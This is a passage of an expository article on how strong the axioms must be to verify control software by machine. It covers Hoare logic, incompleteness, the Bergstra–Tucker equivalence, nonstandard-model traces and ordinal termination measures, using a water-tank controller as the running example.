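# How strong the axioms must be to verify control software by machine

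## Verified controllers and the theories behind their proofs

Formal verification of control software means proving mathematically that a program that steers a physical system meets its specification. The program, called the *controller*, reads sensors and sets actuators, usually in an endless loop. The physical system, such as a water tank, a train or an insulin pump, is called the *plant*. A proof covers every run that the engineers' model of controller and plant allows, not just the runs they tested. Such proofs are long and people make mistakes in them, so engineers write them in a formal language and have a computer check each step.

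Every proof starts from axioms. Some describe the program and the plant, and others are mathematical and state which numbers, functions or sets exist and how they behave. The standard theories that supply the mathematical axioms vary widely in strength, from a theory of addition up to set theory with extra axioms about very large infinities. A true claim about the controller may have no proof if the theory is too weak, and a theory with a false axiom may prove a false claim.

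### A tank with one pump

Suppose a tank can hold 100 units of water, and its level h is a whole number. In each cycle the controller reads h, then turns the pump off if h is at least 90, turns it on if h is at most 20, and otherwise leaves it as it was. The level then rises by 1 if the pump is on and falls by 2 if it is off. The tank starts at level 50 with the pump on.

The example simplifies an old classroom exercise. Bredereke (2003), in *water level controller*, modelled a tank with the same two rates for HyTech, an automatic checker for systems that mix switching with continuous change. In that model, the level varies continuously and each switch takes two units of time to act, so the water rises to 12 although the controller reacts at 10. The example here uses whole numbers and whole cycles to avoid these complications for now.

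One can simulate this tank by hand. The level climbs to 90 in 40 cycles, drops to 20 in the next 35, and takes 70 more to return to 90. After cycle 145 the level and the pump are as they were after cycle 40, so the system repeats those 105 cycles forever and the level never exceeds 90. This simulation is a proof, but it works only because the system has so few states. Most controllers have far too many to run through, and for them the usual tool is an *invariant*, a condition that holds at the start and that every cycle preserves.

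For the tank, "h lies between 19 and 90" is an invariant. The pump runs in a cycle only if the controller has just read 89 or less, so the cycle ends at 90 or less. The pump is idle only if the reading was 21 or more, so the cycle ends at 19 or more. These two steps cover infinitely many cycles. The run from 50 never reaches 19, but an invariant may include states that never occur.

### What "correct" means for a program that never ends

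A program that takes an input and returns an output is *partially correct* if any result it returns is right, and *totally correct* if it also always finishes. For example, a program can search for an odd perfect number by testing the odd numbers in order and returning the first that equals the sum of its proper divisors. This program is partially correct, but nobody knows whether it is totally correct, because nobody knows whether an odd perfect number exists.

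A controller has no final output, so its specification has to concern the whole run. Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, treat a run as an infinite sequence of states and a property as a set of such sequences. A program has the property if every run it can produce belongs to the set. (Programs that stop fit the scheme too, if one repeats their last state for ever.) Within this scheme they define two kinds of property:

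- A *safety* property prohibits some bad event. If a run violates the property, there is an identifiable point in the run after which no continuation can repair the damage.
- A *liveness* property requires some good event. Every finite beginning of a run, however unpromising, has at least one continuation that satisfies the property.

"The level never exceeds 100" is a safety property of the tank. "Whenever the pump goes off, it later comes on again" is a liveness property, because no finite idle period violates it. Adding a deadline turns it into a safety property, because "the pump comes on again within 35 cycles" is violated at the thirty-sixth idle cycle. Engineers usually want the deadline, since without it the pump could stay off for any finite time and still satisfy the property.

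Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. Total correctness, for instance, combines partial correctness (safety) with termination (liveness). The two kinds of property need different arguments. A safety proof uses an invariant, whereas a liveness proof uses a quantity that falls at every step and cannot fall forever. For example, while the tank's pump is off, the whole number h drops by 2 each cycle, so it cannot stay above 20 indefinitely.

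A controller's outer loop must run forever and preserve its invariant, while the routines it calls, such as those that filter a sensor reading or search a table, must finish before the next cycle is due. Verifying the controller therefore requires a safety proof for the loop and a total correctness proof for each routine.

### Theories, derivations and machine checks

A *formal theory* consists of a precisely defined language, a set of axioms and some rules of inference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* requires that a mechanical procedure be able to decide whether a formula is an axiom and whether a rule has been applied correctly. A *derivation* is a finite list of formulas in which each is an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a rule. A computer can therefore check, in finite time, whether any finite list of formulas is a derivation.

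The standard example is Peano arithmetic (PA), the usual theory of the natural numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. It has seven basic axioms about zero, the next number, addition and multiplication, and on top of these the induction scheme

φ(0) ∧ ∀x (φ(x) → φ(x + 1)) → ∀x φ(x)

for every formula φ of the language. That makes infinitely many axioms, but recognising one is routine. The argument about the tank is a case of induction, with φ(n) as "after n cycles the level lies between 19 and 90".

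Engineers build derivations with a *proof assistant*, a program whose *kernel* accepts or rejects each finished proof. If the kernel is correct, the last line of any proof it accepts is a theorem of the theory. Whether the theorem is true depends on the theory, and whether it applies to a physical system, such as a steel tank, depends on the model. A derivation that is easy to check can still be hard to find, because in most theories a search for a proof may run forever without an answer.

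Four properties of theories will matter, and each can hold where another fails.

A theory is *consistent* if no sentence can be derived from it along with its negation. Every sentence can be derived from an inconsistent theory, so a machine check against such a theory is worthless. But even a consistent theory can have false theorems. For example, if PA is consistent, it remains consistent when the axiom "PA is inconsistent" is added, although that axiom is false.

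A theory is *sound* if all its theorems are true of the intended objects. On the ordinary view that PA's axioms are true of the natural numbers, PA is sound, because the rules of logic derive only true statements from true ones. The enlarged theory is unsound because its added axiom is false.

A theory is *complete* if, for every sentence of its language, either the sentence or its negation is provable in the theory. Alfred Tarski showed in 1948 that the elementary theory of the real numbers with addition and multiplication is complete. This is surprising because the corresponding theory of the whole numbers is not.

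A theory is *decidable* if some procedure determines, for any sentence, whether the sentence is a theorem. A decidable theory need not be complete. Propositional logic, the logic of "and", "or" and "not", is decidable by truth tables, but neither the letter A nor its negation is a theorem. A complete theory is decidable if its theorems can be listed mechanically, because one can wait until the sentence or its negation appears in the list.

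### The ladder of theories

This table lists the theories that occur in proofs about software, from the weakest at the top to the strongest at the bottom.

| Theory | What its sentences are about |
|---|---|
| Presburger arithmetic | They concern natural numbers under addition and comparison, without multiplication of one variable by another. |
| Primitive recursive arithmetic (PRA) | They concern natural numbers and all functions that a program can compute with loops whose number of passes is fixed in advance, with induction only for formulas free of "for all" and "there is". |
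| Peano arithmetic (PA) | They concern natural numbers under addition and multiplication, with induction for every formula. |
| Second-order arithmetic | They concern natural numbers and sets of natural numbers, which is enough to encode real numbers and ordinary analysis. |
| Higher-order logic (HOL) | They concern numbers, functions on numbers, functions on those functions, and so on through every finite level. |
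| ZFC, the standard set theory with the axiom of choice | They concern sets of every kind, including infinite levels above all the finite ones. |
| ZFC with inaccessible cardinals | They concern sets again, but among them are sizes so large that ZFC cannot prove they exist. |

Logicians order theories by *consistency strength*. A theory ranks above another if its axioms suffice to prove that the other is free of contradiction. From PRA upwards, every theory in the table ranks above the one before it in this sense. The reason is clearest in set theory. *Independence and Large Cardinals*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes the universe of sets as a series of levels that starts from the empty set, with each level containing all subsets of the one before. The first infinite level satisfies every axiom of ZFC except the one that asserts an infinite set, and that fragment is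 as strong as PA. The next level corresponds to second-order arithmetic. An inaccessible cardinal marks a level at which all the axioms of ZFC hold. An axiom asserting that such a level exists therefore provides a model of ZFC, and a theory with a model cannot contain a contradiction.

Theories cannot all be ranked in a single order of strength, because logicians can construct pairs in which neither theory is at least as strong as the other. They have found no such pair among theories that arose naturally in mathematics, but that is an observation about known examples.

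The tank controller can be verified in a weak theory. Its update rule only adds, subtracts and compares, so "if h lies between 19 and 90 before a cycle, it does so afterwards" is a sentence of Presburger arithmetic. That theory is complete and decidable, so an algorithm can settle the sentence without a person having to search for a proof. In the worst case the running time grows doubly exponentially with the length of the sentence, but this sentence is short. Describing a program's state after n cycles generally requires functions defined by recursion, which primitive recursive arithmetic (PRA) has.

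### Π1, Σ1 and Π2 claims

How strong the axioms must be to prove a claim depends partly on the claim's logical form. The three forms relevant here all build on a check that a computer can complete in finite time.

A *Π1 claim* has the form "every number passes this check". "The tank never overflows" is one. Here the number n is a count of cycles, and the check simulates n cycles and compares the level with 100. If a Π1 claim is false, some number fails the check, and a long enough test would find it.

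A *Σ1 claim* has the form "some number passes this check". Examples are "there is an odd perfect number" and "this routine finishes on input 7". If a Σ1 claim is true, it can be proved from just the seven basic axioms of PA, without induction, by verifying one number that passes the check.

A *Π2 claim* has the form "for every number there is another such that the pair passes this check". One example is "the routine always finishes": for every input there is a finished computation on that input. A device that Stephen Kleene introduced in 1936, and that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Recursive Functions* sets out in detail, shows that the check is finite. Programs, inputs and step-by-step records of computations can all be coded as numbers. Kleene's relation T(e, x, s) holds when s encodes a complete record of program e running on input x. Checking a given record requires only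 a bounded search, so T is primitive recursive and well within the scope of PRA. "Program e finishes on x" is then written ∃s T(e, x, s), and "program e always finishes" is written ∀x ∃s T(e, x, s).

No finite experiment can in general settle a Π2 claim, such as the claim that a routine finishes on every input. A routine still running after a billion steps may stop at the next one, and success on a billion inputs doesn't prove success on the others. But with a computable bound b(x) fixed in advance, the claim "the routine finishes on every x within b(x) steps" is Π1. Deadlines thus simplify the logical form of a claim, just as they turn liveness into safety. Since controllers have deadlines anyway, much of what engineers want to prove about them is Π1.

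### Gödel's two theorems

In 1931 Kurt Gödel showed that no consistent formal theory from PRA upwards proves every true Π1 claim. His *first incompleteness theorem*, as strengthened by J. Barkley Rosser in 1936, states that any consistent formal theory with a modest amount of arithmetic is incomplete, meaning that it neither proves nor refutes some sentence of its language. The *second incompleteness theorem* states that no consistent formal theory with slightly more arithmetic, an amount PRA already includes, proves its own consistency. Neither theorem applies to Presburger arithmetic or Tarski's theory of the reals, because these theories cannot express enough about whole numbers.

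The consistency of a theory is itself a Π1 claim (no number encodes a derivation of 0 = 1), so a controller's safety can be made to depend on it. Suppose a saboteur alters the tank program so that in cycle n it also checks whether n encodes a derivation of 0 = 1 in ZFC, and if so locks the pump on. The altered tank overflows if and only if ZFC is inconsistent. If ZFC is consistent, the tank never overflows, but ZFC cannot prove this. ZFC with an added axiom that an inaccessible cardinal exists can. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem also explains why PA with the false axiom "PA is inconsistent" is consistent, because a contradiction there would amount to a proof in PA that PA is consistent.

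The theorems concern what can be derived in a given theory and do not settle whether a claim has a convincing proof by other means. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, any sentence that cannot be proved in one theory can be proved trivially in another that includes it as an axiom. The axiom is then difficult to justify.

Real control software does not search for contradictions in set theory, and how strong a theory is needed to verify such software is an open question. How much theory does a proof need when the program has loops and data structures, the plant obeys differential equations, and a particular proof assistant checks the proof? How does the guarantee depend on that theory, and what remains of it if the theory is unsound or the checker has a bug? And how do the proof and its guarantee change when the controller contains a neural network, as some now do, whose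 behaviour is learned from data and not written as rules by an engineer?

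## How much arithmetic Hoare logic needs

In 1969 C. A. R. Hoare published a small set of rules for proving partial correctness. A claim in his system is a *Hoare triple* {p} S {q}, which means that if p holds before the program S runs and S finishes, then q holds afterwards. The conditions p and q, called the precondition and the postcondition, are formulas about the program's variables. The programs here are *while-programs*, whose variables hold natural numbers and whose only constructs are assignment, sequence, "if" and "while". They can still compute everything that any other programming language can.

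### The rules

| Rule | What one must already have | What one may conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Assignment | nothing | {p[e/x]} x := e {p} |
| Sequence | {p} S₁ {r} and {r} S₂ {q} | {p} S₁; S₂ {q} |
| Conditional | {p ∧ b} S₁ {q} and {p ∧ ¬b} S₂ {q} | {p} if b then S₁ else S₂ {q} |
| Loop | {r ∧ b} S {r} | {r} while b do S {r ∧ ¬b} |
| Consequence | p → p₁, {p₁} S {q₁} and q₁ → q | {p} S {q} |

In the assignment rule, p[e/x] stands for p with the expression e in place of x. The rule works backwards. For h ≤ 90 to hold after h := h + 1, the condition h + 1 ≤ 90 must hold before it. In the loop rule, r is the invariant. None of the rules shows that a loop finishes. Proving that requires a ranking function, a quantity that falls with every pass.

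Bergstra and Tucker (1981), in *Hoare's Logic and Peano's Arithmetic*, describe the system as having two tiers, the rules about programs and a separate formal theory T about the data. They write HL(T) for the combination. Only the consequence rule uses T, because its implications p → p₁ and q₁ → q must be theorems of T. The other four rules only copy, combine and substitute formulas, which requires no axioms about numbers. Once someone has chosen the invariants and the conditions between statements, only a list of implications about numbers remains, and the proof succeeds if T proves them.

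### One cycle of the tank

Let u be 1 when the tank's pump is on and 0 when it is off. One cycle of the controller and the tank together is then this program, C:

```
if h ≥ 90 then u := 0 else if h ≤ 20 then u := 1 else u := u;
if u = 1 then h := h + 1 else h := h − 2
```

Let I be the invariant 19 ≤ h ≤ 90. The goal is {I} C {I}. Since C is a sequence of two statements, the sequence rule requires a condition R that holds between them. A suitable R combines three parts: 19 ≤ h ≤ 90; if u = 1, then h ≤ 89; and if u is not 1, then h ≥ 21. The conditional rule splits the first statement into three branches and the second into two, and the assignment rule turns each branch into an implication that the consequence rule needs:

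1. If 19 ≤ h ≤ 90 and h ≥ 90, then h ≥ 21 (the pump goes off).
2. If 19 ≤ h ≤ 20, then h ≤ 89 (the pump goes on).
3. If 20 < h < 90, then 21 ≤ h ≤ 89 (the pump stays as it was).
4. If 19 ≤ h ≤ 89, then 19 ≤ h + 1 ≤ 90 (the level rises).
5. If 21 ≤ h ≤ 90, then 19 ≤ h − 2 ≤ 90 (the level falls).

Apart from 0 ≠ 1, the proof uses no other arithmetic. The third fact depends on no whole number lying between 20 and 21, and the others would hold for fractions too. All five are linear, meaning none multiplies two variables, so they lie within Presburger arithmetic.

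### A postcondition for an endless loop

The controller repeats C forever, so the whole program is "while true do C". From {I} C {I} the loop rule yields {I} while true do C {I ∧ ¬true}. No state satisfies that postcondition, so it implies every assertion, and the consequence rule also yields {I} while true do C {h = 1000}. This is sound because a triple concerns only the state after the program finishes, and this program never finishes, so every postcondition holds vacuously. The premise {I} C {I} and the fact that I holds at the start, where h = 50, guarantee that I holds after every cycle. The level also stays within the bounds during each cycle, because it changes only at the last step.

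One can still put the guarantee into a triple by having the loop stop when something goes wrong:

{true} h := 50; u := 1; while h ≤ 100 do C {false}

The postcondition "false" holds in no state, so this triple means that the program never finishes. The program would finish only if the level exceeded 100 after some cycle. The proof uses the same invariant and one more linear fact, that h ≤ 90 and h > 100 cannot both hold. Any Π1 claim can take this form, because a loop can check 0, 1, 2 and so on and stop at the first number that fails. Asking how strong T must be for safety proofs is therefore the same as asking which true triples of the form {true} S {false} HL(T) can prove.

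The tank proof covers infinitely many cycles although Presburger arithmetic cannot, in general, describe the state of a program after n cycles. The loop rule makes up for this, because it is itself a form of induction, on the number of passes. The following triple shows the effect in isolation:

{true} y := 0; while y ≠ x do y := y + 1 {0 + x = x}

The loop invariant is 0 + y = y. It holds for y = 0 by the axiom x + 0 = x, and each pass through the loop preserves it by the axiom x + (y + 1) = (x + y) + 1. The triple therefore needs only the basic axioms of PA, even though proving "0 + x = x for every x" directly also requires induction. Facts about numbers enter a Hoare proof only through the consequence rule, but over a weak theory the loop rule adds some induction.

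### Cook's theorem

Stephen Cook proved in 1978 that every true triple has a proof in Hoare logic under two assumptions, which Xu, Sui and Zhang (2017) set out in *Completeness of Hoare Logic over Nonstandard Models*. The first is that the language of the conditions is *expressive*, meaning that for every precondition p and program S, some formula describes exactly the states in which S can finish after starting in a state where p holds. The second is that the consequence rule may use every sentence that is true of the data. Logicians call this result *relative completeness*, and it has counterparts for systems that mix programs with differential equations.

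The language of arithmetic is expressive, and the next part explains why. The second assumption is much harder to meet. No computer can list all the true sentences of arithmetic, and no formula of arithmetic even defines the set of them, so a proof checker cannot use them all as axioms.

No smaller theory is enough if any formula may serve as a condition. Suppose T extends PA, all its theorems are true, and A is a true sentence that T does not prove. The triple {true} x := x {A} is true, since the program does nothing and A holds anyway. But HL(T) does not prove the triple, because it could do so only if T proved A. We learn nothing about programs from this example, since the triple is unprovable only because of its postcondition.

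Xu and colleagues cite a result by Richard Lipton that only two kinds of data, the natural numbers and finite structures, are expressive for while-programs. A real controller's data are finite because its variables have a fixed width. But ten 32-bit variables already have 2³²⁰ states, so engineers usually reason about the numbers with general laws, which come from a theory like PA.

### Building the strongest postcondition

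Cook's theorem assumes all of true arithmetic. Bergstra and Tucker asked what happens if one has only PA, or some other theory T that extends it. They gave a method that computes from any p and S a formula SP(p, S), the *strongest postcondition*, which describes exactly the states in which S can finish after starting in p. Then they proved that

HL(T) proves {p} S {q} if and only if T proves SP(p, S) → q.

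The formula follows the structure of the program. For an assignment,

SP(p, x := e) = ∃y (x = e[y/x] ∧ p[y/x]),

where y is the value that x had before. For example, if the tank's level lies between 19 and 89 and then rises by 1, the formula is ∃y (h = y + 1 ∧ 19 ≤ y ≤ 89), which simplifies to 20 ≤ h ≤ 90. For a sequence one applies the construction twice, so SP(p, S₁; S₂) is SP(SP(p, S₁), S₂). For a conditional one takes both branches and joins them with "or": SP(p ∧ b, S₁) ∨ SP(p ∧ ¬b, S₂).

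Loops are harder because nobody knows in advance how many passes there will be. The formula for "while b do S" has to express that there is a finite series of states such that p holds in the first, b holds in all but the last, each pass of S leads from one state to the next, and the last is the current state, where b is false. But the variables of PA stand for numbers, not series of states. Kurt Gödel solved this problem by coding a whole series as one number.

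Suppose the series consists of the tank's first three levels, 50, 51 and 52. Take b = 50 (a number now, not the loop condition) and form the divisors b + 1, 2b + 1 and 3b + 1, which are 51, 101 and 151. The number a = 15,605 leaves the remainders 50, 51 and 52 when divided by them. The Chinese remainder theorem guarantees that such an a exists for every finite series, provided that the divisors are larger than the entries and no two of them share a factor, and one can always choose b so that they do. The pair (a, b) then becomes a single number by the formula

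(a + b)(a + b + 1)/2 + b,

which yields a different number for every pair. Here it yields 122,547,390, and from that number one can recover a, b and all three levels. If a state has several variables, the same pairing formula first merges them into one.

"There is a finite series of states" thus becomes "there is a number w". The coding multiplies variables, so it cannot be expressed in Presburger arithmetic even if the program itself only adds. PA also proves that any coded series can be extended by one entry, so a proof in PA can treat a loop one pass at a time.

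The right-to-left direction of the equivalence starts by showing that HL(PA) proves {p} S {SP(p, S)}. For a loop, the invariant is "some series of passes from a state satisfying p leads to the current state", and PA proves that this holds at the start and that every pass preserves it. If T proves SP(p, S) → q, the consequence rule then gives {p} S {q}.

For the left-to-right direction, suppose HL(T) proves a triple about a loop using some other invariant r. T proves that r holds at the start and that each pass preserves it. By induction on the number of passes, T then proves that r holds in every state the loop can reach, and hence that SP(p, S) implies q. Since r can be any formula, T needs induction for every formula, which PA provides.

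HL(PA) and PA are therefore equally strong. As a corollary, Bergstra and Tucker show that if several theories extending PA, even infinitely many, each prove a triple, then the theorems common to all of them suffice to prove it. So engineers who disagree about which axioms to add to PA do not need to settle the disagreement if they can all prove the triple.

The equivalence does not make proofs easier to find. The strongest postcondition of the tank's loop describes the states that the tank can reach, but proving that none of them is an overflow still requires finding an invariant such as "h lies between 19 and 90". A program need not have an invariant this simple. According to Xu, Zhang and Sui (2017), in *On Completeness Results of Hoare Logic Relative to the Standard Model*, Krzysztof Apt, Jan Bergstra and Lambert Meertens showed in 1979 that invariants which a computer can check in each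 state do not always suffice, even if p and q can be checked the same way. Formulas of the form "some number passes this check" always suffice, and the strongest postcondition has this form whenever p is simple. Checkable invariants also suffice if an auxiliary variable is added.

### Which arithmetical truths are missing

Incompleteness can arise without a strange specification like the example with A in the postcondition. Apt showed in a 1981 survey that even if every precondition and postcondition is just "true" or "false", no consistent extension of PA whose theorems a computer can list proves all the true triples.

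The argument uses the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program ever finishes. No algorithm solves it. Suppose such a theory T proved all these triples. Given a program S, one could run it on every input in parallel while listing the theorems of HL(T). If S finishes on some input, one of the runs will stop. If S never finishes, the triple {true} S {false} is true and will eventually appear in the list. The triple cannot appear if S does finish on some input, because PA proves every true claim that a program finishes on a particular input, so T would be inconsistent. This procedure would therefore decide whether S ever finishes, which is impossible.

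Xu and colleagues showed that the least extension of PA that proves all true triples with conditions "true" and "false" is PA together with every true Π1 sentence. All of these sentences are needed because PA proves each one equivalent to the claim that some program never finishes. This theory also proves every true triple whose precondition has the form "some number passes this check" and whose postcondition has the form "every number passes this check", since such a triple is itself a Π1 claim. Conditions like "h lies between 19 and 90" fall well within these limits. If a separate triple for each particular input is enough, as for a controller that always starts from the same state, the precondition and postcondition can each have one more quantifier.

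They also showed that conditions with more alternations between "for all" and "there is" require adding true sentences with correspondingly more alternations, and that only unrestricted conditions require all of true arithmetic. Control software therefore needs a much weaker assumption than Cook's. But no computer can list all the true Π1 sentences, so any theory that a proof assistant can implement leaves some safe programs without a proof of safety.

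### A program that searches for a contradiction

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem supplies an explicit example. Let K(n) be the check that n encodes a derivation of 0 = 1 in PA, which a while-program can perform as a subroutine. Consider

{true} n := 0; while ¬K(n) do n := n + 1 {false}.

If PA is consistent, no number n passes the check K(n), so the loop never ends and the triple is true. To prove the triple, one might try the weakest possible invariant, "true". Each pass preserves it, and the loop rule yields the postcondition K(n). Getting from there to the postcondition "false" by the consequence rule requires the implication K(n) → false. The statement that this implication holds for all n is the statement that PA is consistent, which PA cannot prove if it is consistent.

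The equivalence of Bergstra and Tucker shows that no invariant avoids the obstacle. If there were a proof in HL(PA) with any invariant, PA would prove SP(true, S) → false. PA also proves that if any number passes the check K, the loop stops at the least such number, so the strongest postcondition holds there. PA would therefore prove that no number passes the check, and hence prove its own consistency.

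Every theory above PA in the ladder proves that PA is consistent, and the short proof with the invariant "true" succeeds over any of them. Each of these theories has its own counterpart to the program, and the sabotaged tank controller is one for ZFC.

This program and the tank's both give rise to a triple of the form {true} S {false}, but the consequence rule needs only a few linear facts for the tank, while for the search it needs a single implication as strong as the consistency of PA. The search example is contrived, and Bergstra and Tucker remark that it is very hard to find true statements that mean something to a mathematician but that PA cannot prove. The theorems so far establish that no fixed theory covers all programs, but they leave open whether any program written for a practical purpose needs axioms beyond PA to verify.

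### Runs that continue past every ordinary number

The runs of a program give another way to describe what these methods can prove. Andréka, Németi and Sain used them in *A Characterization of Floyd-Provable Programs* to describe the method that Robert Floyd published in 1967, two years before Hoare's. Floyd's programs consist of numbered commands with jumps between them. One attaches a condition to each command and proves that if it holds before the command is executed, the condition of the command executed next holds afterwards. Over PA and its true extensions, Floyd's method proves the same results as Hoare's rules, as Xu and colleagues confirmed.

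The description relies on *nonstandard models*, which are structures that satisfy the axioms of PA, as the natural numbers do, but also contain elements larger than every natural number. The natural numbers 0, 1, 2, … come first in such a structure. The infinite elements follow in blocks, and each block is ordered like the integers …, −1, 0, 1, …, so it has no first member.

Andréka and colleagues treat all these elements as moments of time in a program's run. A *trace* assigns a state to each moment, and one step of the program must lead from the state at moment a to the state at moment a + 1. This condition alone permits absurd runs. The tank's level could stay between 19 and 90 at every ordinary moment and yet be 1000 at some infinite one. The level would have been 1002 just before, and 1004 before that, and since the block has no first moment, no step of the trace violates the program.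 To exclude such runs, they call a trace *continuous* if it satisfies induction, meaning that any formula that is true of the first state and preserved by each step is true of every state. The absurd run is not continuous, because "h lies between 19 and 90" holds at the start and is preserved by every step, but later fails.

They proved that, for any theory T containing PA, Floyd's method proves a program correct if and only if the program is correct on all continuous traces in all models of T. If Floyd's method proves the program correct, the conditions attached to the commands combine into one formula that holds at the start and that every step preserves, so by continuity it holds throughout the trace. For the converse, they attach to each command the condition "some coded series of steps leads here", which is the strongest postcondition again. The theorem still holds for programs that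 use extra functions and relations, even if T has induction axioms only for formulas of pure arithmetic. Jeff Paris and László Csirmaz proved this extension, which had long been an open problem.

For standard runs, which finish after an ordinary finite number of steps or not at all, the method is incomplete. A program that merely counts shows why:

{K(x)} y := 0; while y < x do y := y + 1 {false}

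If PA is consistent, no ordinary x satisfies K(x). PA cannot prove this, so it has nonstandard models in which some infinite x satisfies K(x). A standard run that counts up to an infinite x never finishes, so the triple holds in those models too, and thus in every model of PA. But a continuous trace also runs through the infinite moments and finishes with y = x. The triple fails on that trace, so neither Floyd's method nor Hoare's can prove it over PA.

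The extra traces are a fiction, since a controller never runs for an infinite number of cycles. But no set of first-order axioms can exclude them, because none defines which elements of its models are the ordinary numbers. Andréka and Németi add, in *Abstracts for publications in nonstandard dynamic logic*, that correctness on standard runs is not even stable in set theory.

### Methods that prove more than Floyd's

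Andréka and her colleagues then compared methods by the reasoning about time that each permits. In their *nonstandard dynamic logic*, formulas can refer to moments of time as well as to data, and a method corresponds to a set of axioms about time. According to Andréka and Németi, Floyd's method amounts to induction over time for formulas without quantifiers over moments, such as "the level is now at most 90". Being able to compare moments as earlier and later does not let one prove more programs correct. One can prove strictly more programs correct if one can also add moments together, or use induction for formulas that quantify over moments, such as "at every moment so far the level was at most 90". A single "for all moments" in the induction formula is enough. When they published that result, it was still open whether a single "there is a moment" is enough.

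This additional strength depends on the theory of the data. If that theory contains PA, full induction over time proves no more than Floyd's method does, because a formula about the current state can refer to the whole past through one number, so quantifying over earlier moments adds nothing. Full induction over time can therefore prove more only over data theories that do not contain PA, such as Presburger arithmetic and most theories of lists or other symbolic data that have no arithmetic to code a history with. Automatic tools favour such theories because they are decidable. Over these theories, a program may have no proof by Floyd's method even though a method that can refer to earlier moments proves it correct.

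## Proving termination, and the ordinals it takes

Safety also requires that the routines inside a controller's cycle finish, which neither Floyd's method nor Hoare's loop rule shows. If a routine in the tank controller hangs while the pump is on, the pump keeps running and the tank overflows, even though every completed cycle preserves the invariant.

To prove total correctness, one adds a ranking function, or *measure*, t to the loop rule. Brotherston, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Cyclic Proofs in Hoare Logic and its Reverse*, give the rule in this form, apart from the letters:

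from {r ∧ b ∧ t = k} S {r ∧ t < k} conclude {r} while b do S {r ∧ ¬b}

The extra variable k records the value of t before the pass. If t is always a natural number, it cannot fall forever, so the loop ends, and the number of passes is at most the starting value of t.

Suppose the tank's sensor delivers a voltage v, and a routine looks v up in a sorted table with entries 0 to 1024. It starts with lo = 0 and hi = 1024 and repeatedly halves the gap:

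```
while hi − lo > 1 do
  mid := (lo + hi) / 2, rounded down;
  if table[mid] ≤ v then lo := mid else hi := mid
```

The termination measure is hi − lo. While the gap is at least 2, mid lies strictly between lo and hi, so both branches shrink the gap. That alone limits the loop to 1,023 passes. But each pass halves the gap, so the loop takes ten passes, which is the number an engineer would compare with the deadline.

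### Measures beyond the natural numbers

Now suppose a routine may query a slow sensor x more times, and after each query it must wait the number of ticks given in the sensor's reply. The variable y holds the number of ticks left to wait.

```
while x > 0 or y > 0 do
  if y > 0 then y := y − 1
  else x := x − 1; y := reply()
```

This loop always finishes, because only x replies can arrive and each causes a finite wait. But no upper bound on the number of passes can be computed from x and y at the start, because the first reply may exceed any number chosen beforehand.

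*Ordinals* provide a measure for such loops. They continue the natural numbers with a first infinite ordinal ω, then ω + 1, ω + 2 and so on, then ω·2, later ω², ω³ and eventually ω^ω. Every ordinal below ω^ω is a polynomial in ω with natural-number coefficients, such as ω²·3 + ω·5 + 2. The larger of two such ordinals is the one with the larger coefficient at the highest power where their coefficients differ. A computer can store such an ordinal as a finite list of coefficients, so neither the program nor the proof has to handle an infinite object.

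Ordinals are useful as measures because no sequence of them decreases forever. The waiting loop has the measure ω·x + y. A tick lowers y by one. A query replaces ω·x with ω·(x − 1) + y, which is smaller however large the new y is.

If the engineer caps each reply at 50 ticks, the natural number 51·x + y is enough to prove termination. A query then replaces 51·x with at most 51·(x − 1) + 50, which equals 51·x − 1.

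A program that takes no input during its run never strictly needs an ordinal measure. If it always finishes, the number of remaining loop passes is a natural number that falls by one with each pass. But proving that this number exists for every starting state is the same as proving termination. An ordinal measure can be much easier to write down because it doesn't require knowing the running time.

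### The Ackermann function with a stack

The standard example is a function that Wilhelm Ackermann published in 1928 and Rózsa Péter later simplified:

- A(0, n) = n + 1
- A(m + 1, 0) = A(m, 1)
- A(m + 1, n + 1) = A(m, A(m + 1, n))

Its values grow very fast. A(2, n) is 2n + 3 and A(3, n) is 2^(n+3) − 3, but A(4, 2) already has 19,729 digits. In the last equation one call sits inside another, so a while-program needs a stack to remember the outer calls. A pending entry p on the stack means "when the current value v is known, compute A(p, v)". (The stack can be coded as a single number, as Gödel's method codes a series of states.)

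```
while m > 0 or the stack is not empty do
  if m = 0 then remove the top entry p; m := p; n := n + 1
  else if n = 0 then m := m − 1; n := 1
  else put m − 1 on the stack; n := n − 1
```

The program starts with an empty stack, and when the loop ends the result is n + 1. Since n, m and the stack can each grow, none of them can serve as a measure. Instead, let X be the *natural sum* of ω^m·(n + 1) and a term ω^(p+1) for each entry p on the stack. The natural sum adds the coefficients of matching powers of ω, as in adding polynomials. The measure is ω·X + n, where multiplying by ω raises every exponent in X by one. If X falls, the measure falls even if n grows, because n is finite and any fall in X lowers ω·X by at least ω.

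Before an entry p is removed, the current pair is (0, n), which contributes n + 1 to X, and p contributes ω^(p+1). Afterwards the pair is (p, n + 1), which contributes ω^p·(n + 2). That is less than ω^(p+1) alone, so X falls.

**Lowering m.** The pair (m, 0) contributes ω^m, and its successor (m − 1, 1) contributes ω^(m−1)·2. Again X falls.

**Adding an entry.** Before the step, the pair (m, n) contributes ω^m·(n + 1). Afterwards, (m, n − 1) contributes ω^m·n and the new entry m − 1 contributes ω^m, so the total is unchanged. X therefore stays the same, but n drops by one, so the measure also falls. The measure includes "+ n" to handle this step.

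The computation of A(2, 1) starts like this:

| Current pair (m, n) | Pending entries | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | none | ω³·2 + 1 |
| (2, 0) | 1 | ω³·2 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | ω³ + ω²·2 + 1 |
| (1, 0) | 1, 0 | ω³ + ω²·2 |
| (0, 1) | 1, 0 | ω³ + ω² + ω·2 + 1 |
| (0, 2) | 1 | ω³ + ω·3 + 2 |
| (1, 3) | none | ω²·4 + 3 |

Seven more passes yield the result, 5.

### Why this takes more than Σ1 induction

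Checking that the measure falls takes only elementary arithmetic, but proving that no sequence of ordinals below ω^ω falls forever is harder. A natural place to start is IΣ1, the part of PA that allows induction only for formulas of the form "some number passes this check". Charles Parsons proved in 1970 that the functions IΣ1 can prove total are exactly the primitive recursive ones, which a program can compute using only loops whose number of iterations is fixed before they start (recalled in Steila and Yokoyama, 2015, *Reverse mathematical bounds for the Termination Theorem*).

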